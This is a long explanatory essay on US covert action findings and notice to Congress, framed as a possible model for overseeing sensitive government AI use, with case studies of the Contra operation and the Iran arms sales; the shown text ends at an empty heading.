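# Covert action findings and notice to Congress as a check on sensitive government AI

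## How US law authorizes a covert action and informs Congress

A covert action is an operation in which the United States government tries to change political, economic or military conditions in another country while hiding its role. People associate the practice mainly with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022) lists among the known examples the 1953 coup in Iran, the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the secret war in Laos and the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Under current law, a president may order a covert action only after formally determining that it is necessary, which is called making a finding. The executive branch must also inform Congress's two intelligence committees or, in some cases, a group of eight leaders, but it does not need their approval.

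Whether notifying Congress can substitute for requiring its consent is an old question in intelligence law, and it now applies to artificial intelligence. One proposal for controlling the government's most sensitive uses of AI borrows two requirements from covert action law, a finding and notice to Congress. Another would require Congress to pass a law authorizing such uses first.

British surveillance law includes a consent requirement. Under the "double lock" of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's decision to issue a surveillance warrant normally takes effect only after a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, approves it. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect before the Commissioner's review, but it lapses if the Commissioner then refuses approval.

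A second lock here means a requirement that a body outside the one ordering an action consent before the action may lawfully proceed. Notice is weaker because it means only telling designated members of Congress about an action, without giving them power to approve or veto it. Section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *General congressional oversight provisions*, explicitly provides that the congressional intelligence committees' approval is not a "condition precedent" to starting any significant intelligence activity, including a covert action.

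### What counts as a covert action

The core rules are in section 3093 of the same title, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. The section applies only to US government activities that are meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, and in which the government intends its role to stay hidden. Because the test is what the government intended, an operation is still a covert action even if a reporter exposes it on its second day.

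The section does not cover every secret operation. The Defense Department calls an operation "clandestine" if it conceals the activity itself, such as secret surveillance of a foreign facility, and "covert" if it conceals who is behind it. Clandestine operations need no finding, as the Congressional Research Service explains, though some still require notice to Congress.

Section 3093 also takes four groups of activity out of the definition:

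- activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, along with traditional counterintelligence, operational security and administrative work;
- traditional diplomatic or military activities, and routine support to them;
- traditional law enforcement by US agencies, and routine support to it;
- routine support to the open activities of other US agencies abroad.

The military exception causes the most trouble because Congress never defined "traditional military activities" in the statute. The House and Senate negotiators who settled the text explained their intent in a conference report, *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1991), which the Congressional Research Service quotes at length. They wrote that a US military commander must direct and control the activity, and that it must relate to current or anticipated hostilities involving US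 forces. Hostilities count as anticipated only once the top civilian command has approved the activity or the planning for hostilities. The US role in the overall operation must also be apparent or due for public acknowledgment, even if the activity itself stays secret permanently.

A 1990 Senate Intelligence Committee report similarly explains "routine support." The committee counted false documents, foreign currency, maps and hidden stores of weapons as routine, provided that the government would acknowledge the operation as a whole. It did not consider it routine to secretly recruit or train foreign nationals to take part in a possible US military operation, and said that this required a finding. The Defense Department calls that kind of work "operational preparation of the environment" and treats it as a traditional military activity. By 2009, the House Intelligence Committee had complained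 that the department used the label so freely that the distinction had become "all but meaningless."

Whoever labels a secret operation a covert action or a military operation decides much of what Congress will hear about it, and when. A covert action generally requires a finding and advance notice to the intelligence committees. For many secret military operations, the Defense Department instead informs the armed services committees, usually after the operation has begun and often as part of a briefing on a larger campaign. An operation run by the military can also be labeled a covert action. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, has described the bin Laden raid, for example, as a covert action that ran under a military chain of command.

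### The finding

In a finding, the president determines that a covert action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every department or agency that may fund the action or take a significant part in it. Personnel from outside the CIA who take part must follow either the CIA's rules or their own agency's written rules.

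The finding must also disclose whether the government expects to use a third party it does not control, such as a foreign government or a private financier. Negotiators disputed this requirement in 1990 and 1991. President George H. W. Bush vetoed an earlier bill, arguing that disclosing third parties' identities would hamper American diplomats in sensitive talks. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that under the compromise that followed, Congress would learn of a third party's involvement but not its identity.

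Normally the president makes the finding in writing and in advance. If the United States must act immediately and there is no time to draft a written finding, someone must record the president's decision in writing as it is made, and a written finding must follow as soon as possible and within 48 hours. The 48-hour limit applies to the written finding and does not set a deadline for telling Congress.

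Outside that window, a finding cannot authorize a covert action, or any part of one, that has already taken place. Without this bar, a president could authorize an operation after it came to light by signing a backdated approval.

A finding may not authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a US statute, but the law does not mention foreign or international law. It also bans covert action intended to influence political processes, public opinion, policies or media in the United States. Because this ban depends on intent, propaganda that officials aim at a foreign audience does not clearly violate it if some of the material reaches the United States.

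Within those limits, a finding can be as narrow or as broad as the president likes. A president cannot waive the statutory limits by executive order, but section 3093 sets no penalty for breaking its rules and gives courts no role. That leaves Congress and officials inside the executive branch to notice a violation and object. In the BBC's *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action*, Mick Mulroy, a former CIA paramilitary officer and Pentagon official, says that there "really isn't any limitations" and that restrictions on the CIA come from executive orders, which a president can rewrite. His claim overstates the president's legal freedom but is more accurate about enforcement.

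### Who in Congress learns of it, and when

Agency heads have a general duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of all covert actions, including significant failures. They must also hand over material that either committee requests for its work, including the legal basis for an operation. In meeting both duties, agencies may have due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. But under section 3091, they cannot read the law as permission to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorized disclosure. The committees and the agencies largely negotiate how these two provisions fit together in a given case.

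For the finding itself there are three routes.

Ordinarily, the president must report the finding in writing to the full House and Senate intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation begins.

A president who determines that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access may instead report to the Gang of Eight. These are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and ranking minority member of each intelligence committee. The president may add other congressional leaders. This notice, too, should come before the operation starts. The 1991 negotiators wanted presidents to reserve it for actions so sensitive or so dangerous to life that as few people as possible should know about them. They also expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge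 just as tightly among its own staff, but the statute contains neither expectation.

If the president gives neither kind of prior notice, the president must fully inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why notice did not come first. The statute doesn't specify a number of days, and the arms sales to Iran in the 1980s led to a lasting dispute over what the phrase means. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, a Congressional Research Service report, observes that a president who skips prior notice apparently can't limit the later report to eight people, because the duty is then owed to the committees. The agency's later summary, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), makes this less clear by attaching the "timely fashion" rule to Gang of Eight notice.

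By whichever route the report travels, the chair of each intelligence committee must receive a copy of the finding with the president's signature. Limited notice brings extra duties, most of which Congress added in 2010 after quarrels over briefings on surveillance and interrogation:

- The president must give written reasons for limiting access.
- The other members of the intelligence committees must learn that a finding exists and that only the smaller group has seen it, and they must receive a general description consistent with the reasons for secrecy.
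- The president must keep a record of which members received the finding and on what date.
- Within 180 days the president must either open the finding to all members of both committees or submit a new statement of why access must stay limited.

The 180-day review allows a president to keep the details from most committee members indefinitely by signing a new statement each time. Each statement starts another 180 days, with no limit on the number of renewals. The new statement goes only to the Gang of Eight, although the Congressional Research Service wrote in 2013 that it goes to every committee member.

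Notice does not end with the original finding. The president must report in writing any significant change to an approved covert action, and any significant undertaking under an existing finding, in the same manner as a new finding. In judging what is significant the president has to consider whether the activity

- carries a significant risk of loss of life,
- expands existing authorities,
- uses significant money or other resources,
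- requires notice under the funding rules,
- could expose intelligence sources or methods, or
- could seriously damage diplomatic relations if it leaked.

This matters because findings can last for years, and an operation that begins with leaflets may later involve weapons. But the president makes the judgment, and members of Congress who don't know about the change can't contest it.

### Where the money comes from

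Section 3094, in the part of the US Code titled *War and National Defense*, bars any department or agency from spending money on a covert action until the president has signed a finding or issued one in another way that section 3093 permits. The second option seems to cover an emergency decision that an aide records at the time. The clause sets no further condition on spending, such as a committee's consent.

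Congress's general control of intelligence budgets still applies. An intelligence agency may spend appropriated funds on an activity only if Congress specifically authorized them for that activity or one of a few exceptions applies. "Specifically authorized" normally means that the activity and the amount appeared in a formal budget request and that Congress both authorized and appropriated the money. Agencies may also move funds from one activity to a higher-priority one after notifying Congress. They may never spend funds on an activity for which Congress has denied funding.

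New covert actions seldom wait for the annual budget. Their first money generally comes from the CIA's Reserve for Contingencies, which Congress funds each year without knowing what will come up. Before drawing on the reserve, the CIA director must notify the "appropriate congressional committees" of the intent to use it. Section 3094 defines these as the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers, a wider audience than a finding gets. The provision does not include an option to notify only eight members. However, it must operate "consistent with" section 3093, and an administration could argue that those words carry over that section's Gang of Eight option, though the text does not settle the matter.

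Even here the committees cannot refuse. Their leverage comes later, when the CIA asks Congress to refill the reserve or to put a continuing program into the regular budget. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the Gang of Eight could persuade the committees not to replenish the fund if the eight first told their colleagues why. To stop an operation outright, as the BBC noted, Congress has to legislate or cut off the money, and a president can veto either kind of bill. The process is also largely secret. The intelligence title of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) authorizes sums listed only in a classified schedule. It also provides that authorizing the money does not authorize any intelligence activity that other law forbids.

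Informed members can also use persuasion. Peter Hoekstra, formerly the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, reportedly recalled complaining to President George W. Bush at least once and getting a policy changed. Some observers believe an administration would think hard before going ahead over the objections of the leaders it briefs. That is plausible, but only if the president cares what those leaders think.

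### How the rules took this shape

No statute required President Eisenhower to tell Congress when he approved the overthrow of Iran's government in 1953. The first such requirement, the Hughes-Ryan amendment, became law in December 1974, after press reports of secret operations in Southeast Asia and of CIA spying on antiwar activists in the United States. It barred spending on a CIA covert action until the president had found the action important to national security, and it required reports to as many as eight congressional committees. Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike each led an investigation in 1975. The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House created its own in 1977.

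The Gang of Eight dates back to a failed rescue mission in April 1980, when President Carter sent the military to free American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees beforehand because he feared a leak. Most members reportedly sympathized, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was less happy. He suggested that future presidents could at least tell a smaller number of members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know."

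Congress took up the idea in the oversight act it passed that autumn. The bill in the Senate Intelligence Committee's report required agencies to keep the two intelligence committees informed, allowed the president to limit prior notice, and specified that the committees' approval was not required, a provision Senator Howard Baker had pushed for. Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, expected the eight leaders to decide when their committees should hear the rest, under procedures that the committees would write. As of 2013, the Congressional Research Service could find no such general procedures in either committee's rules.

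The present section 3093 dates from 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to support rebels in Nicaragua. The new statute set out the contents of a finding, the 48-hour rule and the ban on retroactive approval. Both parties supported it, and the House agreed to the final text by 419 votes to 4, according to Voteview, in *102nd Congress > House > Vote 228* (1991). Later amendments have not changed its basic design. Besides the 2010 amendments, Congress added a duty in 2014 to plan for the public exposure of each type of covert activity, and in 2023 it corrected a single word. The table of contents of the December 2025 intelligence title lists no section on covert action findings, although a provision elsewhere in the very long act could have made a change by cross-reference.

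### An invented operation, day by day

Suppose a president wants the CIA to secretly fund an opposition radio network in a foreign country. The president limits notice of the finding to the Gang of Eight, and the first money comes from the contingency reserve. Suppose also that the CIA director notifies all four committees, in general terms, about the use of the reserve on the day the eight leaders learn of the finding.

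| Date | What happens | May money flow? | Who in Congress knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20 | CIA officials send a proposal to the White House | No; there is no finding | Nobody |
| March 1 | The president signs the finding | Not from the reserve; its notice is still outstanding | Nobody |
| March 3 | The president reports the finding, with written reasons for limiting access; the CIA director gives the reserve notice | Yes | The eight leaders know the details; other intelligence committee members have a general description; the appropriations committees know that reserve money will move |
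| March 5 | The operation begins | Yes | As before |
| June 10 | The president decides to arm a militia that protects the transmitters and reports the change | Yes, once any further notice for reserve money has gone out | The eight leaders know of the weapons |
| August 30 | The 180 days run out and the president submits a new statement of reasons | Yes | As before |
| October 1 | A new fiscal year begins and the CIA needs fresh funds | Only as the new budget, a refilled reserve or another exception allows | As before, unless the president or the eight leaders have widened the circle |

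If all eight leaders, from both parties, tell the president on March 3 that the plan is reckless, the operation may still lawfully begin on March 5. In Britain, a Judicial Commissioner who refused a warrant at the same stage would normally have stopped it. The American leaders can argue, ask for documents, or try to win over colleagues, though secrecy rules may prevent them from briefing those colleagues. Their first real chance to use the budget comes in the autumn, seven months into the operation, and most of the members voting on it will not know what the money is for.

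In an emergency, a covert operation may start before the finding is written. If the president approves the operation by telephone at 10 p.m. on March 1, an aide records the decision at once, and the written finding is due by 10 p.m. on March 3. The president must still notify the committees or the Gang of Eight before the operation starts, or else inform the full committees afterward, in a timely fashion and with an explanation. If notice comes afterward, members who would have objected may learn of the operation too late to prevent it.

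No one in Congress can lawfully refuse permission at any date in the table, in either variant. Whether notice still restrains a president depends on details that the statute leaves partly open, and the same three questions apply to every case from the 1980s to 2026. The first is whether notice arrives before the operation, while members can still change it, or after it is over. The second is whether it goes to the full committees, the eight leaders, or a smaller group that the president chooses. The third is what the recipients can do with the information, given the votes they have and the secrecy they must keep.

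## Nicaragua, 1981–1984: what informed committees could do

In December 1981, President Reagan signed a finding that authorized the CIA to support the Contras, armed groups fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. His administration was briefing both intelligence committees by the end of that month, so more members than the Gang of Eight received early notice. But Congress did not ban the funding until October 1984, and the White House then kept the operation going without telling Congress.

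### The finding and the first limits, 1981–1982

The administration described the operation as a way to stop weapons moving from Nicaragua to rebels in El Salvador. Its first money came from the CIA's contingency reserve. Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House committee, objected almost at once in a December 1981 letter to CIA Director William Casey, but the operation went ahead. According to a chronology later prepared by White House lawyers, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* files, Boland worried about the number and tactics of the US-backed rebels, whether the United States would control them, and the risk of clashes between Nicaragua and Honduras.

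The operation soon grew. In 1982 Casey decided to back Edén Pastora, a former Sandinista commander who insisted on fighting in southern Nicaragua, although El Salvador lies to the north. The congressional committees that later investigated the Contra operation wrote in *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) that two officials thought the 1981 finding did not cover supporting him. They were Casey's deputy, Bobby Inman, and Donald Gregg of the National Security Council (NSC) staff. Gregg drafted a wider finding in July 1982, but Reagan never approved it, and the CIA supported Pastora anyway.

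Both committees used a classified annex to the intelligence authorization act of September 27, 1982, to limit how the CIA could use its reserve money in the region. In December, after press accounts of a "secret war," Representative Tom Harkin proposed a public ban on aid for any military activity in or against Nicaragua. Boland offered a weaker substitute, which he described as the same in substance as the classified limit. It barred the CIA and the Defense Department from giving military support to armed groups "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua" or provoking fighting between Nicaragua and Honduras. The House adopted it 411 to 0, and it became law on December 21, 1982, as the first Boland amendment.

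The two sides soon disagreed about the word "purpose." Boland argued that the CIA could not aid a group that itself intended to overthrow the Sandinistas, as the Contras openly did. The administration replied that only the American purpose counted, and pointed out that the House had voted down a second Harkin proposal that would have made the recipients' intent the test. Senator Christopher Dodd had anticipated this dispute, calling the bill the legislative equivalent of "blue smoke and mirrors" on the day it became law.

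### A new finding and a spending cap, 1983

In January 1983 Senator Patrick Leahy, a member of the Senate committee, went to Central America with committee staff. He found that the operation had grown beyond what the committee thought had been described to it, and that officials were unsure what it was for. That April Barry Goldwater, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate committee, said the administration was respecting the letter and spirit of the Boland amendment, but Boland, his House counterpart, saw an apparent violation.

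The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence chose to bargain. On May 6 it voted 13 to 2 to let the CIA continue until the fiscal year ended in September, but it wanted a new plan for the following year. The committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1985) describes what followed. The committee would approve no more money until the administration set out its objectives in a new finding. Casey brought an outline on August 3, and members told him it was too broad and ambitious. Reagan signed a revised version, and on September 20 Casey and Secretary of State George Shultz presented the finding, which largely met the committee's concerns.

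This is the best-documented case from Nicaragua of members changing a finding by objecting in private, though they were also withholding money. The administration, which had previously claimed only to be intercepting arms, also gained from the exchange. An official told the New York Times the next day that the government could now say it was supporting the rebels until Nicaragua stopped subverting its neighbors. The committee then approved the funding almost unanimously.

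The House debated the operation in secret session on July 19 and in open session on July 28, and voted that month to stop all aid to the Contras. It voted to do so again later, by 243 to 171, on the next year's intelligence bill. The Senate's version of the bill contained no open restriction, so the two chambers had to negotiate.

The House side could have forced a deadlock and killed both the intelligence and defense bills. Boland explained afterward that it settled because the CIA would otherwise have drawn on temporary government funding and its contingency reserve, which together held far more than the compromise allowed. The chambers agreed to cap spending for the fiscal year at $24 million from all sources, including anything spent since October 1, and wrote the cap into laws of December 8 and 9, 1983. Boland expected the money to last until June 1984, when the administration would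 have to ask for more.

### The mining of the harbors

CIA-directed teams began mining Nicaragua's harbors in early January 1984. The House committee was first briefed about it on January 31. The Senate committee's staff director, Rob Simmons, told The New York Times (1984) that he had asked in late January for a briefing in early February, but the CIA sought two delays and came only on March 8. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the committee's vice chairman, said that two-hour meeting included only a single, obscure sentence about the mining. Members heard much the same sentence on March 13.

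Meanwhile, Goldwater was on the Senate floor defending a request for another $21 million for the Contras. When a committee member said that the president had approved the mining, Goldwater denied it, then learned the next day that it was true. The Senate approved the money on April 5, and the Wall Street Journal reported the CIA's role on April 6.

Goldwater wrote to Casey on April 9, and the press printed the letter as *Goldwater Writes CIA Director Scorching Letter* (1984). He called the mining an act of war, complained that his House counterpart had known about it while he had not, and told Casey that "this is no way to run a railroad." On April 10 Casey gave the committee his first formal account, in a closed session that most senators attended. The Senate then voted 84 to 12 for a nonbinding resolution against spending any money on mining.

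Casey at first told CIA employees that the agency had met every legal requirement. Moynihan announced on April 15 that he would resign as vice chairman. On April 26 Casey apologized "profoundly" to the committee and accepted that he had not informed it adequately or in time. Moynihan stayed in the post. Senator Jake Garn, a member of the committee, disagreed with its judgment that Casey had failed to notify it.

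Most of the argument that spring concerned the poor notice to the Senate, but the better notice to the House is more revealing because it had no visible effect on the mining either. Boland considered his committee properly briefed, and it knew about the mining more than two months before the public did. Otis Pike, who had led the House's 1975 investigation of the intelligence agencies, said in a filmed commentary held by the WPA Film Library that neither briefing ended American participation and that "leaks - and nothing but leaks - stopped the mining." House members may have objected in private, but the House had already voted to end the whole operation and then settled for a spending cap, so they had little left to threaten until the money ran out.

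### The Casey agreement and the funding ban

The mining had exposed a gap in the reporting rules. Everyone agreed that a new covert action required prior notice, but not on whether a new step in an existing action did. On June 6, 1984, Casey signed a written agreement with the Senate committee, with Reagan's approval. It required prior notice of a new step if the step was significant because of its political sensitivity, possible harm, use of US personnel or need for high-level approval. The committee would also receive a yearly briefing on every covert action.

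A draft joint review from October 1985, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Intelligence Oversight* files, concluded that the procedures "generally have worked well." It added triggers for notice, such as the first delivery of lethal equipment in an operation. By then, the NSC staff had been running military aid to the Contras and concealing it from Congress for more than a year. The agreement regulated what the CIA director reported, but much of the operation had moved to people outside the CIA.

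The House had refused the extra $21 million, and the CIA's money for the Contras ran out by June 1984. On August 2 the House voted 294 to 118 to prohibit further support. On October 3, six months after the mining became public, the Senate rejected a similar ban by 57 to 42. Members of its intelligence committee, the senators who knew the operation best, opposed the ban by 9 to 6.

The House prevailed in the final negotiations, though the Senate won a way to reopen the question. Section 8066 of the spending law that Reagan signed on October 12, 1984, is now known as the second Boland amendment. It barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support military operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly. Aid could resume after February 28, 1985, but only if the president justified it in a report and Congress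 approved it by joint resolution. Reagan sought approval in April 1985. The Senate voted in favor, 53 to 46, but the House voted against, 248 to 180.

Military aid to the Contras thus required Congress's approval as well as notice to the committees, and the House refused to give it. The president's NSC staff got around this by raising money from foreign governments, supervising arms purchases and giving the Contras military advice, and later by using diverted profits from secret arms sales to Iran. Government lawyers disagreed about whether the ban applied to that staff. According to the White House chronology, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it did, while the president's Intelligence Oversight Board advised in September 1985 that it did not. *Iran-Contra Affair* rejected the board's reading, on the ground that any agency carrying out a covert operation was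 "involved in intelligence activities."

### What each lever costs

Informed members had several ways to push back, and they used most of them between 1981 and 1984. Where possible, the times below come from the Nicaraguan case.

| Lever | What it costs members | How long it takes | How a president can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private objection | Little, but members cannot rally outside support | About four months for the 1983 finding | Ignore it, unless the members control something the president needs |
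| Demand for documents | Staff time, and some goodwill with the agency | Five days to four weeks in late 1984 | Delay, answer narrowly, or cite the protection of sources |
| Secret budget | Bargaining within and between the committees; the public cannot see the limit | Nine to ten months from the first finding to the first limit | Read the limit narrowly, draw on reserve money, or veto the bill |
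| Open funding ban | Majorities in both chambers and public debate about a secret operation | Nearly three years from the finding; six months from the press report on the mining | Veto it, or find money and staff outside its terms |
| Closed session of the chamber | A wider circle of people who know the secret | A day, once the chamber agrees to meet | Little chance to prevent it, but the session binds nobody |
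| Hold on a nomination | An unfilled post and quarrels with colleagues | As long as the senator holds out, and only when a post is open | Wait, or rely on an acting official |

Committees can get quick answers by demanding documents, but only if members know what to ask for. In October 1984 the press revealed that the CIA had produced a manual for the Contras, parts of which readers could take as a call for assassination. Goldwater demanded a full briefing on October 17, and the committee heard from CIA officials five days later. In November, after the press alleged that CIA officers had coached Contra leaders in lobbying Congress, Moynihan asked Casey for a written report. Four weeks later Casey replied, relying on the agency's own files and staff, that it had "no record or recollection" to support the charge.

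*CIA Reportedly Got 'License to Kill' Terrorists*, a Los Angeles Times article that relies on unnamed sources, describes a similar case outside Nicaragua. After the Washington Post connected Lebanese intelligence agents to a bombing, the committees demanded an explanation and obtained the language of a November 1984 finding on terrorism. In all three cases a news story prompted the question. Moynihan had described the problem as "we cannot know what we are not told" at an earlier confirmation hearing for the CIA's deputy director.

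The open ban was the strongest tool, partly because Congress attached it to a bill that funded much of the government, so the president could not veto the ban without vetoing the rest. But this route moved the decision away from the members who knew the most. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complained that because a spending bill settled the matter, members of the two intelligence committees never met to resolve their differences over Nicaragua.

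Only the Senate controls nominations, so the House members who led the fight over Nicaragua could not use them as leverage. *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action*, a 2025 Just Security article, says senators can bargain by delaying a nominee for a top CIA post until the administration changes a policy. The threat works best when a president urgently needs that nominee in office.

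There is much less evidence that private objection can change a plan when the members have nothing else to bargain with. Two cases suggest it can, but neither is strong enough to rely on much. Peter Hoekstra said he got President George W. Bush to change a policy, but he didn't identify the policy, and the story rests on his memory. Reporters also wrote that in 2004 the Bush administration dropped or cut back a plan for the CIA to help favored candidates in Iraq's coming election after Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, objected. Those reports relied on unnamed officials, and a later one claimed that some of the help went ahead through other channels.

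### Conditions on aid to Angolan rebels

Several years later, under President George H. W. Bush, Congress tried a less absolute approach. The CIA was arming rebels against Angola's Soviet-backed Marxist government. Two dissenting Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee worked with the chairman of the House subcommittee on Africa on a bill under which American and Soviet lethal aid would both end as Angola moved toward free elections. The House passed it, and the Senate Intelligence Committee, the full Senate and the president then accepted its approach.

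The Nicaragua ban required the president to stop, whatever the Sandinistas did. The Angola conditions gave the president something to offer in negotiations, since American aid would fall as Soviet aid fell. That probably made them easier for him to accept and gave his staff less reason to look for a way around them. According to Just Security, a senior US official later acknowledged that the conditions "had a positive effect on both sides" and contributed to successful talks on an election. The subcommittee's staff director at the time, who helped write the bill, wrote the article, so this is a participant's favorable account. Both cases still required legislation. The two dissenters could not have imposed the conditions from inside their committee, and needed allies outside it and a public debate.

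### Does notice deter bad plans?

Supporters respond to this slow and uneven record by arguing that notice has its main effect earlier. Officials who know they must explain their plans to Congress will drop those they could not defend, so the committees never have to use their powers. Robert Gates, a career CIA officer who later ran the agency, made this argument in a 1996 memoir quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. After nearly twenty years of secret White House meetings under five presidents, he thought that "some awfully crazy schemes" might have won approval if those present had not expected hard questions and criticism from Congress.

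Notice can deter officials only if they intend to give it and expect Congress to find out. The mining suggests that officials can comply in form while expecting Congress to pay very little attention, as when they disclosed it in one sentence of a two-hour meeting. After the 1984 ban, the NSC staff went further and planned to keep Congress from finding out at all.

They must also expect members to ask hard questions, but the research is discouraging. The political scientist Loch Johnson, whom Just Security quotes, found that "cheerleaders," members who see their job as supporting the agencies, have outnumbered those who press for accountability. The article says this is partly because committee members work apart from their colleagues and voters, deal mostly with the agencies they oversee, and hesitate to seek outside views. Goldwater shows that the label can be too simple. He supported the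 Contra program and defended it in the Senate, yet he protested loudly when he learned that Casey had withheld information from him. He objected mainly to how the administration had treated his committee, and he continued to support the program.

The check also depends on officials caring about the committees' questions. In early 1984 the administration had good reason to care, since it needed more money from Congress within months, but it went ahead with the mining anyway. Goldwater later warned Casey that he would probably lose the House vote because of it. An official who thinks an operation is vital, or expects it to stay secret, may accept the risk of an angry hearing.

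Even if deterrence works, it is hard to observe. A plan that officials abandon in a secret meeting normally stays secret, while failures like the mining become public. The visible cases therefore make notice look weaker than it may be. But secrecy also keeps anyone from checking claims of success like Gates's, and former officials may remember the system as more careful than it was.

Nedal and Schramm, in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (2024), tried to get around this problem with statistics. They measured how much attention Congress paid to covert action using computer-assisted analysis of the Congressional Record, the published record of debates. They compared this with known covert US attempts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War, and added case studies from the archives. Presidents started fewer such operations when attention was higher, which supports Gates's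 view that officials worry about Congress.

The evidence for notice rules themselves is weaker. Nedal and Schramm found that attention restrained presidents independently of the formal rules. In the two datasets they plot, covert interventions fell sharply before the reforms of 1973–75 and rose again under Reagan, when the law already required notice. The data include only operations that researchers know about, and the mood after Vietnam could have made both Congress more watchful and presidents more cautious. Still, the pattern fits Nicaragua, where the committees had notice from 1981 but the tightest restrictions came only after newspapers had made the operation a public controversy.

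## The Iran arms sales, 1985–1986: notice withheld

Members of the intelligence committees knew about the Nicaraguan operation from its first month and argued over it for years. They could not debate the arms sales to Iran, because Congress did not learn of them until a Lebanese magazine published the story in November 1986. The United States had approved the first missile shipment in August 1985.

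### Fourteen months of silence

In the summer of 1985 Israel proposed selling American-made missiles to Iran, which in return was to secure the release of seven American hostages in Lebanon. The deal might also improve relations between Washington and Tehran. The United States had an arms embargo against Iran and was urging other countries not to arm it. Secretary of State Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger repeatedly opposed the sales. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) found that Reagan let Israel go ahead anyway, without signing a finding or notifying Congress.

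A written finding would have settled whether Reagan approved the first sale, but there was none. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said that Reagan had approved it. Reagan agreed at first but later said he could not recall, according to the chronology printed with the abridged report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988).

The CIA became more deeply involved in November, when an airplane belonging to one of its front companies carried 18 HAWK antiaircraft missiles from Israel to Iran. John McMahon, the agency's deputy director, learned days later that no finding covered the flight, and ordered one. On December 5 Reagan signed a finding that purported to approve the shipment after the fact. It described a plain exchange of arms for hostages and did not mention better relations with Iran. John Poindexter, who had just replaced McFarlane,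 destroyed it a year later because, he testified, its release would have embarrassed the president politically.

The CIA argued that approval after the event was enough. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Misled Panel on Iran, Report Claims*, congressional staff answered that the law allowed no covert action until the agency had written permission. They added that under the CIA's theory, intelligence officers could present a president with an operation that could no longer be undone. A finding made in advance therefore protects the president's control of the agencies, whether or not it also helps Congress.

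Reagan signed a finding for further sales on January 6, 1986. The CIA's general counsel then warned that letting Israel sell American weapons to Iran might violate the Arms Export Control Act. On January 17 Reagan signed a new finding, under which the United States would ship the missiles itself. Unlike the December document, this one came before the shipments it covered. It also directed the CIA to keep the operation from Congress. *The Barr/Cheney/Bush Turning Point for CIA Notifications to the Senate* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2019) attributes that decision to Reagan and Casey together.

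The Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022) dates the exposure to November 3, 1986, when the magazine Ash Shiraa reported the sales. The administration at first denied the story, then admitted it later that month.

| Date | What happened | Finding | Time until the magazine's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 20, 1985 | Israel ships 96 TOW antitank missiles | None | 14 months and 2 weeks |
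| September 14, 1985 | Israel ships 408 more; Iran's allies free one hostage | None | Over 13 months |
| November 24–25, 1985 | A CIA front company flies 18 HAWK missiles to Iran | None | Over 11 months |
| December 5, 1985 | Reagan approves the November flight | Retroactive | Almost 11 months |
| January 17, 1986 | Reagan approves direct American sales | Written in advance, withheld from Congress | 9 months and 2 weeks |
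| February 1986 | Iran receives 1,000 TOW missiles and frees nobody | As above | Over 8 months |
| May 1986 | McFarlane flies to Tehran with HAWK parts; no release follows | As above | Over 5 months |
| July 1986 | A second hostage goes free, and the remaining HAWK parts follow | As above | About 3 months |
| By November 2, 1986 | Iran receives 500 more TOW missiles; a third hostage goes free | As above | Days |

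During these months the committees had little reason to think anything was wrong. In June 1986 the leaders of the Senate committee reviewed their reporting agreement with Casey, and both sides agreed that it seemed to be working well. Casey had by then withheld the January finding from them for five months. Direct questions about the related Contra operation had not exposed it either. In September 1985 Lee Hamilton, then chairman of the House committee, asked McFarlane whether Oliver North, an NSC aide, was helping the Contras. McFarlane denied it, Hamilton accepted the denial, and the committee dropped the matter.

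The sales also produced money for the Contras, whose military funding Congress had banned. North used a private network called the Enterprise, run by Richard Secord, a retired general, and his associate Albert Hakim. It bought missiles from the US government and resold them to Iran, making more than $6 million on the February shipment and more than $8 million on the HAWK parts. North directed part of the profit to the Contras, which no finding covered, and Poindexter testified that he had approved the diversion. Attorney General Edwin Meese disclosed it on November 25, 1986, as The Village Voice's *Iran-Contra* recounts. According to North, Casey wanted to keep the Enterprise as a permanent way to run operations around the world without congressional review.

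A presidential commission under former senator John Tower reported in February 1987. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi write that it portrayed an out-of-control NSC staff that disdained reporting requirements. That spring William Webster, whom Reagan had nominated to run the CIA, agreed with Senator William Cohen that the affair would never have happened if Congress had known about the sales. Webster may have been right, since the sales contradicted public policy and members could have asked who was handling the money. But Reagan had already overruled his secretaries of state and defense, and the committees could not have refused permission either.

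### What "timely" meant in 1980

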